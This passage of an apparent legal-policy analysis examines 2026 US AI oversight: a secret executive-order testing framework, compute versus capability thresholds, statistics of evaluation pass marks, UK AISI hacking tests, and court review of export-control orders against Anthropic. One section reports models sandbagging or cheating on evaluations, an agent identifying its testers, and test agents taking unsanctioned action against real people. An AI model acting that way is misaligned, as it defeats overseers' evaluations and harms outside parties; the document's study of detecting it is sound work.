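President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also told them to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. Unlike SB 53, the order does not include a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons in its test.

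The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get early access, and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days.

Section 3(c) of the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite this section as their authority for a licence, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Lutnick relied on ECRA and the export regulations, so his licence requirement did not contradict the order's wording. The Center for American Progress calls the resulting framework "voluntary" in name only. Kessler's remark in July about the "tools" available against companies that do not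 take part supports that description, though a developer breaks no rule by declining.

The order's secret threshold makes it harder for developers to plan. A company can work out before training whether SB 53 will cover it. Under the order, it can run its own hacking tests, but it cannot know whether the government's tests are harder or where the threshold is. Waiting for officials to answer may delay a model that turns out not to be covered, while releasing without asking risks an order like Anthropic's. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider building up to 30 days of government access into their release schedules. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thinks officials misclassified its model would need to sue under some other law.

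It is reasonable to argue that the test itself should be secret, because a developer that had the questions could train its model to score well or badly on them, and realistic hacking tasks might reveal weaknesses in systems the government wants to protect. But this justifies hiding the tasks more than the threshold. Officials could describe the level of ability that triggers coverage, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help, and still classify the networks they use to test it. The description would give hostile governments some idea of what worries US officials, but the harm would probably be small because companies already publish so much about their models' hacking skills.

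### What has come out about the framework

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was done (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026), and staff met companies the next day to go over it. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework, so the classification of the benchmarks does not explain why the framework stayed unpublished. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The public and much of the industry also did not know who the trusted partners were (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

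Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports a rough definition from sources who heard about the document at the White House. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but "state of the art" is not clearly defined. If that is accurate, the framework departs from the order, which refers to a threshold on cyber tests and does not distinguish closed models from open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, since no one can recall an open model once people have copied it. Officials might answer that open models are less capable, but then the threshold on cyber tests would exclude them without a separate exemption.

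Companies outside the meetings were at a disadvantage. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The advocacy group Protect Democracy then obtained 132 pages through a records request and lawsuit, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

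### One model under each law

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the company gets 40% of that speed in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training compute is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is three times the EU threshold. If the company offers the model in the EU, it has to notify the AI Office. Unless it can rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk, it also takes on all the duties for such models. Its modest revenue doesn't affect the classification.

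Training the model has taken less than a third of the compute that would make it a frontier model in California, so the company has no duties under SB 53. If the company later used more than another 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26 FLOP and make it a frontier developer. It would then have to publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, because its revenue is under $500 million. If a technology giant bought the company, the buyer's revenue would count too, and the heavier duties would apply as soon as the model passed 10^26 FLOP. New York's law will have the same results from January 2027, except that its deadline for incident reports is shorter.

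Under Executive Order 14409, nobody outside the process can tell whether a particular model is covered, though the company could ask the government. Coverage doesn't depend on compute or revenue. A model that is unusually good at hacking may be covered, but apparently not if the company publishes its weights, whatever its test results.

### Why legislators choose compute anyway

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers know the figure early. According to a recital to the AI Act, quoted by Pinsent Masons, companies allocate compute in advance, so they should know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. A capability test can be run only once there is a model, and by then someone could have stolen the weights or the company could have started using the model internally. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology is to favour definitions that allow early determinations,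 are simple to apply, and can be verified by people other than the developer. The compute calculation above does well on all three. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can check it roughly, without having to agree on what counts as dangerous hacking.

Compute is also much cheaper to measure than a serious evaluation is to run, since an evaluation needs specialists, secure facilities and time. Bommasani and colleagues, in their 2025 report for California, regarded compute as the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but thought it worked best in combination with other measures. Revenue, by contrast, indicates which companies can afford compliance staff, but is a poor guide to the model itself. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged in its findings that their models "may pose significant catastrophic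 risk" in future and might then require another law.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) discusses compute thresholds in *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* as a case of misspecification, a term from AI safety research for a gap between what designers want and what they specify. Legislators want to cover dangerous models, but compute thresholds count arithmetic operations, which can be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is for several reasons.

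Both state laws add a developer's later training, such as fine-tuning, to the compute total, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, 10^26 operations. On a plain reading, someone who downloads another company's frontier model and cheaply trains away its safeguards isn't a frontier developer, even though the result may be more dangerous than the original.

Distillation is harder to count because it can transfer part of a larger model's ability using a fraction of the compute. Removing the distillation clause made New York's law simpler but left a known way around the threshold uncovered.

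Neither state counts the computation a model performs when people use it. A model can improve a great deal by working longer on each question, as o1-mini did, so it can become more capable after release without any change in its training compute. A regulator could also count computation at the time of use, but this varies with each customer and task, so the figure would no longer be known in advance.

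A fixed compute threshold also covers too many models as computing gets cheaper. The EU can correct a threshold that is too broad or too narrow more easily than the states can. Its Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation, providers above the threshold can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the rules to a dangerous model below it. California would need another statute to do the same. But the EU gets this flexibility by letting officials decide about individual models, which restores some of the discretion that a published threshold is supposed to remove.

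How much these errors matter depends on the duty. Requiring an unnecessary transparency report for a harmless model trained with 10^26 operations wastes some staff time, so a proxy is good enough for that purpose. Using the same threshold to block releases would keep a useful product from everyone because of its training compute, while a more dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stayed on sale.

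## Can dangerous capability be measured well enough to carry legal duties?

Tests can now show convincingly that a model has a dangerous ability, at least in hacking. They are much worse at showing that a model lacks one, or at distinguishing between two models near a threshold. A law could impose duties when a model clearly demonstrates a dangerous ability in testing, but it would need extra rules for when the results are doubtful or the model fails to demonstrate the ability.

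To turn a test into a legal trigger, legislators have to choose a harm, a task that represents it, and a pass mark. If the harm is AI breaking into company networks without human help, the task could be taking over a simulated network, and the pass mark could be success in half of the runs. Legislators also have to decide which tools the model gets, how much computation it can use, whether the developer's safeguards are on, and who runs the test.

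Testing a model with its safeguards on rather than off can change whether the law covers it. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can get from the model, while a test with them off measures what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its filters, which is what officials said worried them about Fable 5.

The choice of task matters just as much. Irregular, an AI security firm, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed between 14% and 17%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top, "elite" tier. A legal threshold of 50% would cover GPT-6 Astra if it were based on the easy challenges, but not the medium or hard ones. The difficulty labels are also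 a rough guide, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

A test can only cover dangers that someone has thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends training compute, rather than tests, as the main trigger, and would use tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. A law could also use compute as an easy first filter, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, and then use test results to determine which developers take on heavier duties.

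### What a pass mark can show

Suppose the legal threshold is a 50% success rate and an agency tests two models 20 times each. Model A succeeds 12 times (60%) and model B 9 times (45%), so the law, read literally, covers A but not B. But each result is only a sample of 20 attempts, so the model's true success rate could be higher or lower.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson formula works well for small samples, and researchers already use it for AI pass rates, for example in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025). If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, the ends of the interval are

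(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

This gives about 39–78% for model A and 26–66% for model B. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model is above or below that threshold.

The results don't show that A is better than B either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that checking whether their intervals overlap does not answer that question, and that comparing the models directly is better. If both had a true success rate of 50%, their scores over 20 runs each would still differ by three or more successes about 43% of the time. An agency that regulated A but not B on these results would be treating two companies differently over a gap that chance could easily produce.

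More runs narrow the interval. If model A succeeded in 120 of 200 runs, its interval would be about 53–67%, entirely above the line. Evaluators need about 170 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes putting a bound on one model's rate of harmful answers from the harder task of detecting a difference between two models. A legal trigger needs the bound, while a company complaining that a rival got better treatment would need the comparison. None of the eight safety test suites the paper examined had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a model's rate from 1% to 0.5%. That would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

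Official hacking tests have often used fewer than 20 runs. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A legal threshold of 50% success would have covered the newer Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5, although the uncertainty interval for each included 50%.

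| Result | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval | Side of a 50% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% | Unclear |
| Model B, 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% | Unclear |
| Model A, 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% | Above |
| Newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% | Unclear |

A law can specify how to treat an unclear result. A strict rule might cover a model only if the whole interval is above 50%, which takes at least 15 successes in 20 runs. A cautious rule could cover every model unless the whole interval is below 50%, so 6 successes would be enough for a model to be covered. Models A and B fall outside the strict rule but inside the cautious one. The strict rule puts the risk of error on the public and the cautious rule puts it on developers, so it would make sense to use the cautious rule for reporting duties and the strict one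 for withdrawing a product. Under either rule, one success more or less can still decide a case. Courts tolerate some imprecision in a general rule, and an agency can reduce it by paying for more runs.

### The UK's hardest hacking test

AISI's most recent results were much clearer. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 76–100%, so a dozen runs were enough to put it well above a 50% threshold.

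Zero Energy had stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models worked without human help, and AISI saw them run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

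AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The test also could not show whether the models would escape detection, because the network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access.

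Through a setup error, AISI also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but effectively started with a foothold inside the network. If a law applied to models that can break in from outside, these runs would not prove that either model qualified. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

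GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", noting that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts.

A regulator could afford enough runs for good statistics. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so 170 runs would cost under $30,000 in model usage. Good tests are harder to produce. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but a model beat it the first time it was used. No model had finished The Last Ones until April.

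A test can still trigger legal duties after many models have passed it. If the task is a proxy for a real harm, the law should cover every model that can do it. But a test that every new model passes can't identify the most capable ones or show when a developer should face stricter duties. A law that uses tests for those purposes has to let someone replace them without a new statute.

### Results depend on how hard testers try

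A model may fail a test because it reached the limit that testers usually set on tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces as it works through a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. No model in the study could finish The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

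McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually reached higher scores when given large compute budgets. Tests with a fixed compute limit may therefore most understate the abilities of the newest models, which are the most important for a law to cover. Results also depend on the tools and prompts used. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that on some tasks the way testers drew out a model's abilities mattered much more than which version of the model they tested.

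McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report results across a range of computing budgets. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as the budget grows. A law could treat a pass at any permitted budget as evidence that a model has a capability, but accept a failure as evidence that it lacks one only once extra computation has stopped improving its results.

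On some hacking tasks, though, scores were still rising at the largest budgets AISI tried. Legislators would then have to decide which attackers they care about. A high limit on the test budget shows what a well-funded group could do, while a low one shows what ordinary criminals could do. If the limit were set in dollars, the test would become more demanding as computation got cheaper, without an amendment to the law.

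### Models may behave differently when tested

A model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was. This shows that an agent can work out who is testing it, though not that this agent would have hidden its abilities.

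Models can also score too high by cheating. In July AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can catch some of it by reading the record of what the model did, and AISI has released a tool, Transect, to help them.

Sandbagging is harder to catch, because a model that hides an ability well gives the same answers as a model without it. The proposed remedy is to alter the model and test it again. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments that added random noise to models. Models that weren't sandbagging got steadily worse, but sandbagging models sometimes improved, because the noise disrupted whatever was suppressing their performance. In other experiments, researchers trained models to perform poorly unless given a password, and a little further training on good examples often restored the hidden ability. But the researchers had built this concealment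 themselves, and a model that had learned to hide an ability during ordinary training might be harder to expose.

Regulators can use these methods only if the developer lets them alter or retrain the model, which they can't do through a public chat service. A law that relies on capability tests would therefore have to give regulators that power.

### Developers often test their own models

Under a capability trigger, a developer that tests its own model has an incentive to find that the model falls below the threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and propose independent audits with four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second would give auditors more of the company's private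 information and is the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

Auditors would also have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. These rules don't fully solve the problem of companies paying their own auditors, and the paper calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

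Independent evaluators are of limited use without adequate access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside testers often get little time, limited information and restricted model access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A statute could specify one of the three access levels the paper proposes, which range from putting questions to the model with minimal background information to full access to its internal workings.

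Government testers can avoid the conflict of interest, but they can make serious mistakes. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine hacking test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" directed at real people and organisations. A law that requires tests with safeguards off would also need security standards for the testers.

### Company safety frameworks as drafts for a law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework listing the abilities that would lead them to add protections. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to write such thresholds. Could legislators copy the companies' wording?

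OpenAI's definition comes closest to one a tester could apply. One way a model can reach the "Critical" level for hacking is by being able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI's test bears directly on this, and AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. But the definition doesn't specify how well defended a "hardened" target must be, how often the model must succeed or how much it may spend, so a company could dispute its classification on any of these points.

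The 2025 thresholds of the other two companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would be harder to test. One of Anthropic's depended on whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, so a tester would have to compare what people can do with and without the model. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking depended on whether the model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale, so a tester would also have to forecast who would use the model and what damage they would do with it.

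Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted its peers' best existing practices would have scored 54%.

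The companies also make the final decision themselves. In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made it, OpenAI's leadership decided after advice from an internal safety group, and Google DeepMind relied on internal governance bodies. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from the twelve frameworks who had the final say or a veto. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. That leaves a court or regulator with little to enforce, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count under SB 53 as a company violating its own framework.

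Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare who could classify models. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody checks the result. Regulators have more authority but are slow and tend to use coarse categories. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies models against published tests. Its certification would be a better trigger for legal duties than a company's own judgement, provided the body had the access that outside testers often lack.

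Companies can change their frameworks whenever they like. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had revised its 2023 framework three times, Google DeepMind had revised its 2024 framework twice, and OpenAI had replaced its 2023 framework once. Frequent revision is useful when tests go out of date within months. But Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standard could give others a reason to lower theirs. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to publish their reasons for any material change.

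Legislators could usefully borrow from how OpenAI handled an uncertain result. Before it released Astra, OpenAI said its early tests meant it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security without waiting for proof. A "cannot rule out" standard would cover both model A and model B in the example with 20 runs each. A statute could use this standard for reporting and security duties, and exempt a developer that pays for enough independent runs to show that its model is below the threshold.

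## Can a court review a national security order about an AI model at all?

A court can hear some challenges to a national security order about an AI model. But if the order rests on export-control law, the court cannot review whether the agency gave good reasons that fit its evidence, as it usually would. It may never decide even the narrower challenges that remain if the order ends quickly, stays secret or is given by phone. These obstacles can matter more to a company than whether the government chose a general rule or an order naming one firm.

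### The export-control exemption

Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic rested on ECRA, the export-control statute. Section 4821(a) of Title 50 exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from most of the APA. The APA is in Title 5, and with two exceptions the exemption covers its section 551, everything from 553 to 559, and everything from 701 to 706.

Section 553 requires public notice and comment on rules. Sections 554 to 558 cover hearings and licences, and sections 701 to 706 provide for judicial review, including arbitrary-and-capricious review. Section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, is not on the list, so people can still ask Commerce for records, though it can withhold classified ones. One of the two exceptions preserves a company's right to a hearing before Commerce fines it. In theory, Anthropic could have defied the letter and argued its case at that hearing,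 but the letter also threatened criminal penalties.

The exemption doesn't depend on how many companies a measure covers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was a general rule under ECRA that put the weights of some models on the control list, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Until the Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025, no developer could have used the APA to argue that the threshold was arbitrary. The same would be true of a new ECRA rule that required a licence for every model above a published score on a hacking test.

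ECRA requires the President to tell two congressional committees in advance about amendments to the export regulations and explain the reasons. A letter to one company doesn't amend the regulations, so officials can send it without telling Congress. ECRA also requires notice and comment when the government identifies an emerging technology, but a company can't use the APA to enforce that requirement.

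### The claims that survive

A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, for example by punishing it for its opinions. It can also bring an ultra vires claim, which alleges that officials went beyond the powers a statute gives them.

*The Right Standard for Ultra Vires Claims* (Shah, 2026) explains that courts judge constitutional claims in the ordinary way, by asking whether the action violated the Constitution. In the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), a federal court in California ruled on one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. The company won on free speech, fair procedure, the limits of the Pentagon's statute and arbitrariness. If the Pentagon had acted under ECRA, the two constitutional claims would have been unaffected. The court would have applied a much harder test to the statutory claim, and it could not have considered arbitrariness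 under the APA.

The case of Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, shows how hard that test is to meet. In 2020 Commerce added the company and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which generally cuts off foreign parties from American exports, and accused it of using forced labour. Changji Esquel denied this and sued. ECRA requires the Secretary to list foreign persons who threaten the United States under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in a separate statement of policy, so the company argued that Commerce could not list anyone for human rights abuses.

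Changji Esquel lost at the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, wrote that a plaintiff must show that Congress has not expressly barred this kind of claim, that no other route to review exists, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers by breaking a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough. The court found no such prohibition and cited a clause that lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out ECRA, unless some law forbids it. It also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security.

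Changji Esquel also argued that Commerce had given none of the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires before a listing. The court doubted that a breach of an agency's own regulation could ever support an ultra vires claim. Even if it could, Katsas wrote, this kind of review gave judges "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". He compared the whole claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

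Most objections to the Anthropic letter would fail under this test. A judge could not weigh whether the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was serious, or whether foreign military intelligence was likely to use the model. The complaint that Commerce stretched a regulation about certain countries into a worldwide ban alleges a breach of a regulation. The complaint that the export rules don't cover remote access largely does too. Anthropic would do better to argue that ECRA allows interim controls only on technologies the government has already identified through the statute's process. But Commerce could reply that the statute does not expressly forbid acting sooner, and that the "any other action" clause authorizes it.

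Lawyers disagree about how widely this strict test should apply. Shah, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington affiliate and helped write a brief on the question, argues that courts should use it only where Congress has limited judicial review, and should otherwise simply ask whether the law authorised the action. Her approach would help companies challenge orders under many other statutes, but probably not under ECRA, which does limit review. The D.C. Circuit rejected Changji Esquel's argument that the ordinary test should apply because Congress had removed only one kind of review. The Supreme Court also used the strict test in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), where a statute restricted who could sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that an easier test would let plaintiffs get around such restrictions.

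### The Legion lawsuit

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. Anthropic clearly had standing to challenge the letter, but it was negotiating with the officials who could restore its models and did not sue, although one of its customers did.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company, makes software that drafts documents for lawyers. On June 23, eleven days after the letter, it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement during the case.

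The government could have answered that Anthropic, rather than Commerce, had cut Legion off, since the letter restricted only foreigners. Legion had two good replies. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the letter itself barred them. Legion also alleged in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of penalties. A company with only American staff would have had a weaker case.

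Legion alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The exemption was a direct obstacle to the APA claim. Legion might have argued that the exemption did not apply because remote access is not an export and the letter was therefore never an exercise of ECRA powers. But almost any claim that Commerce exceeded ECRA could be restated that way, and the D.C. Circuit did not let Changji Esquel avoid the exemption by alleging that its listing was unauthorised.

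Another of its arguments was better suited to the strict test. According to Harvard Law Review, the complaint said that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the sanctions statute protects from control. ECRA's section on emerging technologies seems to adopt that protection, which would give a court the specific prohibition it needs. But whether a running AI model counts as informational material is unsettled, so a judge could still have found that the violation was not clear.

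No judge decided any of this, because Legion dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the controls and Legion regained access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

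### Why a short order can escape judgment

Federal courts decide only live disputes. When the government withdraws an order, it can ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer change anything.

The voluntary-cessation exception limits this tactic. In the leading recent case, *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said the government had unlawfully put him on the No Fly List. Officials removed him in 2016 and argued that this ended his lawsuit, but the Supreme Court let the case go on. Howe (2024) explains in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* that a defendant that stops the challenged conduct has a "formidable burden" to show that it won't start again, because it could otherwise stop, get the case dismissed and resume. The government had promised only that it would not relist Fikre based on the information it currently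 had.

Legion could have relied on *Fikre* if it had continued the case. Commerce never conceded that its letter was unlawful, and in July the head of its export-control bureau told Congress that companies now knew what "tools" it had. The government would have replied that it acted because of a particular flaw, which Anthropic had since fixed. Legion would have argued that the next model could have a flaw too. A court would have needed evidence to settle that, and the government held most of it.

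Legion had little reason to pay for that argument once its developers were working again. Federal law rarely compensates companies for losses from an unlawful regulatory order, so winning would have brought it a ruling but no damages.

A second exception covers disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. The Anthropic controls lasted 18 days, while the government ordinarily has 60 days just to answer a complaint. A judge can rule on an emergency request within days, but only if someone sues at once and knows enough about the order to challenge it.

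### Secret letters and classified evidence

Commerce does not publish is-informed letters. Anthropic announced this one itself, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. Until then, outside lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security discussed Commerce's power to stop exports that might help with weapons of mass destruction, but the letter relied on other provisions. If Anthropic had not announced the letter, Legion would have known only that its software had stopped working.

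Courts have ways to manage secrecy once a lawsuit is under way. A judge can read classified documents in private, without the company's lawyers, and can ask the government for an unclassified summary. The company then has to answer evidence it hasn't seen. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a case and sometimes ends the case. The privilege would hurt a retaliation claim most, because the company has to prove why officials acted.

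Companies on the Entity List have similar complaints. Moloney (2025) finds that listing decisions often lack transparency and take a long time, and proposes that officials give each listed party factual reasons and cite the part of ECRA they rely on. Officials could do the same in is-informed letters without revealing their sources. The citation would be especially useful because one of the few things a court can still check is whether an order breaks the statute.

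### Requests that leave nothing to challenge

Before Commerce sent its letter, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards or pull the model, according to David Sacks's account, which Rozenshtein summarises. If Anthropic had pulled it, the public would still have lost Fable 5, but a court would have had no order to review. Something similar happened two weeks later, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

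The APA allows review only of final agency action, which generally means a completed decision with legal consequences. The government can argue that a request has no legal consequences because the company was free to refuse. Some scholars would apply the same limit to ultra vires claims. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, an article by one of them, Murphy, notes that the Supreme Court treats finality pragmatically and allows review of actions whose immediate effects a later ruling might not repair. A delayed launch could be such an effect. OpenAI would still have had to show that the request was really a command.

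Customers would have an even harder time in court. Legion could say that Anthropic had no choice, but a company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have to explain why OpenAI's agreement was not voluntary.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a lawsuit over an alleged informal threat proceed. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had allegedly pressed the insurer Lloyd's to cut ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, and hinted at enforcement if it refused. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), the Court held that Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA" but could not threaten enforcement against companies she regulated in order to suppress the group's advocacy. The NRA could sue without a formal order because the alleged threat was itself the violation.

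*Vullo* would help an AI company that officials had pressured because of its opinions. Anthropic could try to show that a threat was a response to its public refusal to let the military use Claude for certain purposes. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel, and officials said they were worried about what its model could do. A threat made for that reason may be unfair or exceed the government's powers, but it doesn't obviously punish speech. The company would also have to sue officials whose cooperation it needs for its next release.

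### Review by statute, and the choice of form

Congress can protect national security and still let courts review orders against named firms. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude a risky supplier from government purchases, and it gives the supplier 60 days after notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) reports that the Pentagon notified Anthropic on March 4, 2026 that it was using this power, and that Anthropic petitioned five days later. The court ruled on the order in September, and Anthropic lost by two votes to one.

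Under ECRA, a general rule would not restore that kind of review, but it would make a lawsuit easier in practice. A rule has to be public for companies to follow it, and it usually stays in force long enough for a court to decide. It also affects many developers, so the government can't end every challenge by settling with one of them. An order naming one firm need not be public and may not last long enough for a court to decide. The government can also end a challenge by settling with that firm, which has a strong reason to negotiate quietly.

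The named firm's one legal advantage is that it can more easily argue that officials acted out of hostility or denied it a fair hearing, and those constitutional claims are the ones ECRA does not weaken. A developer covered by a published threshold along with its competitors would struggle to make either argument.

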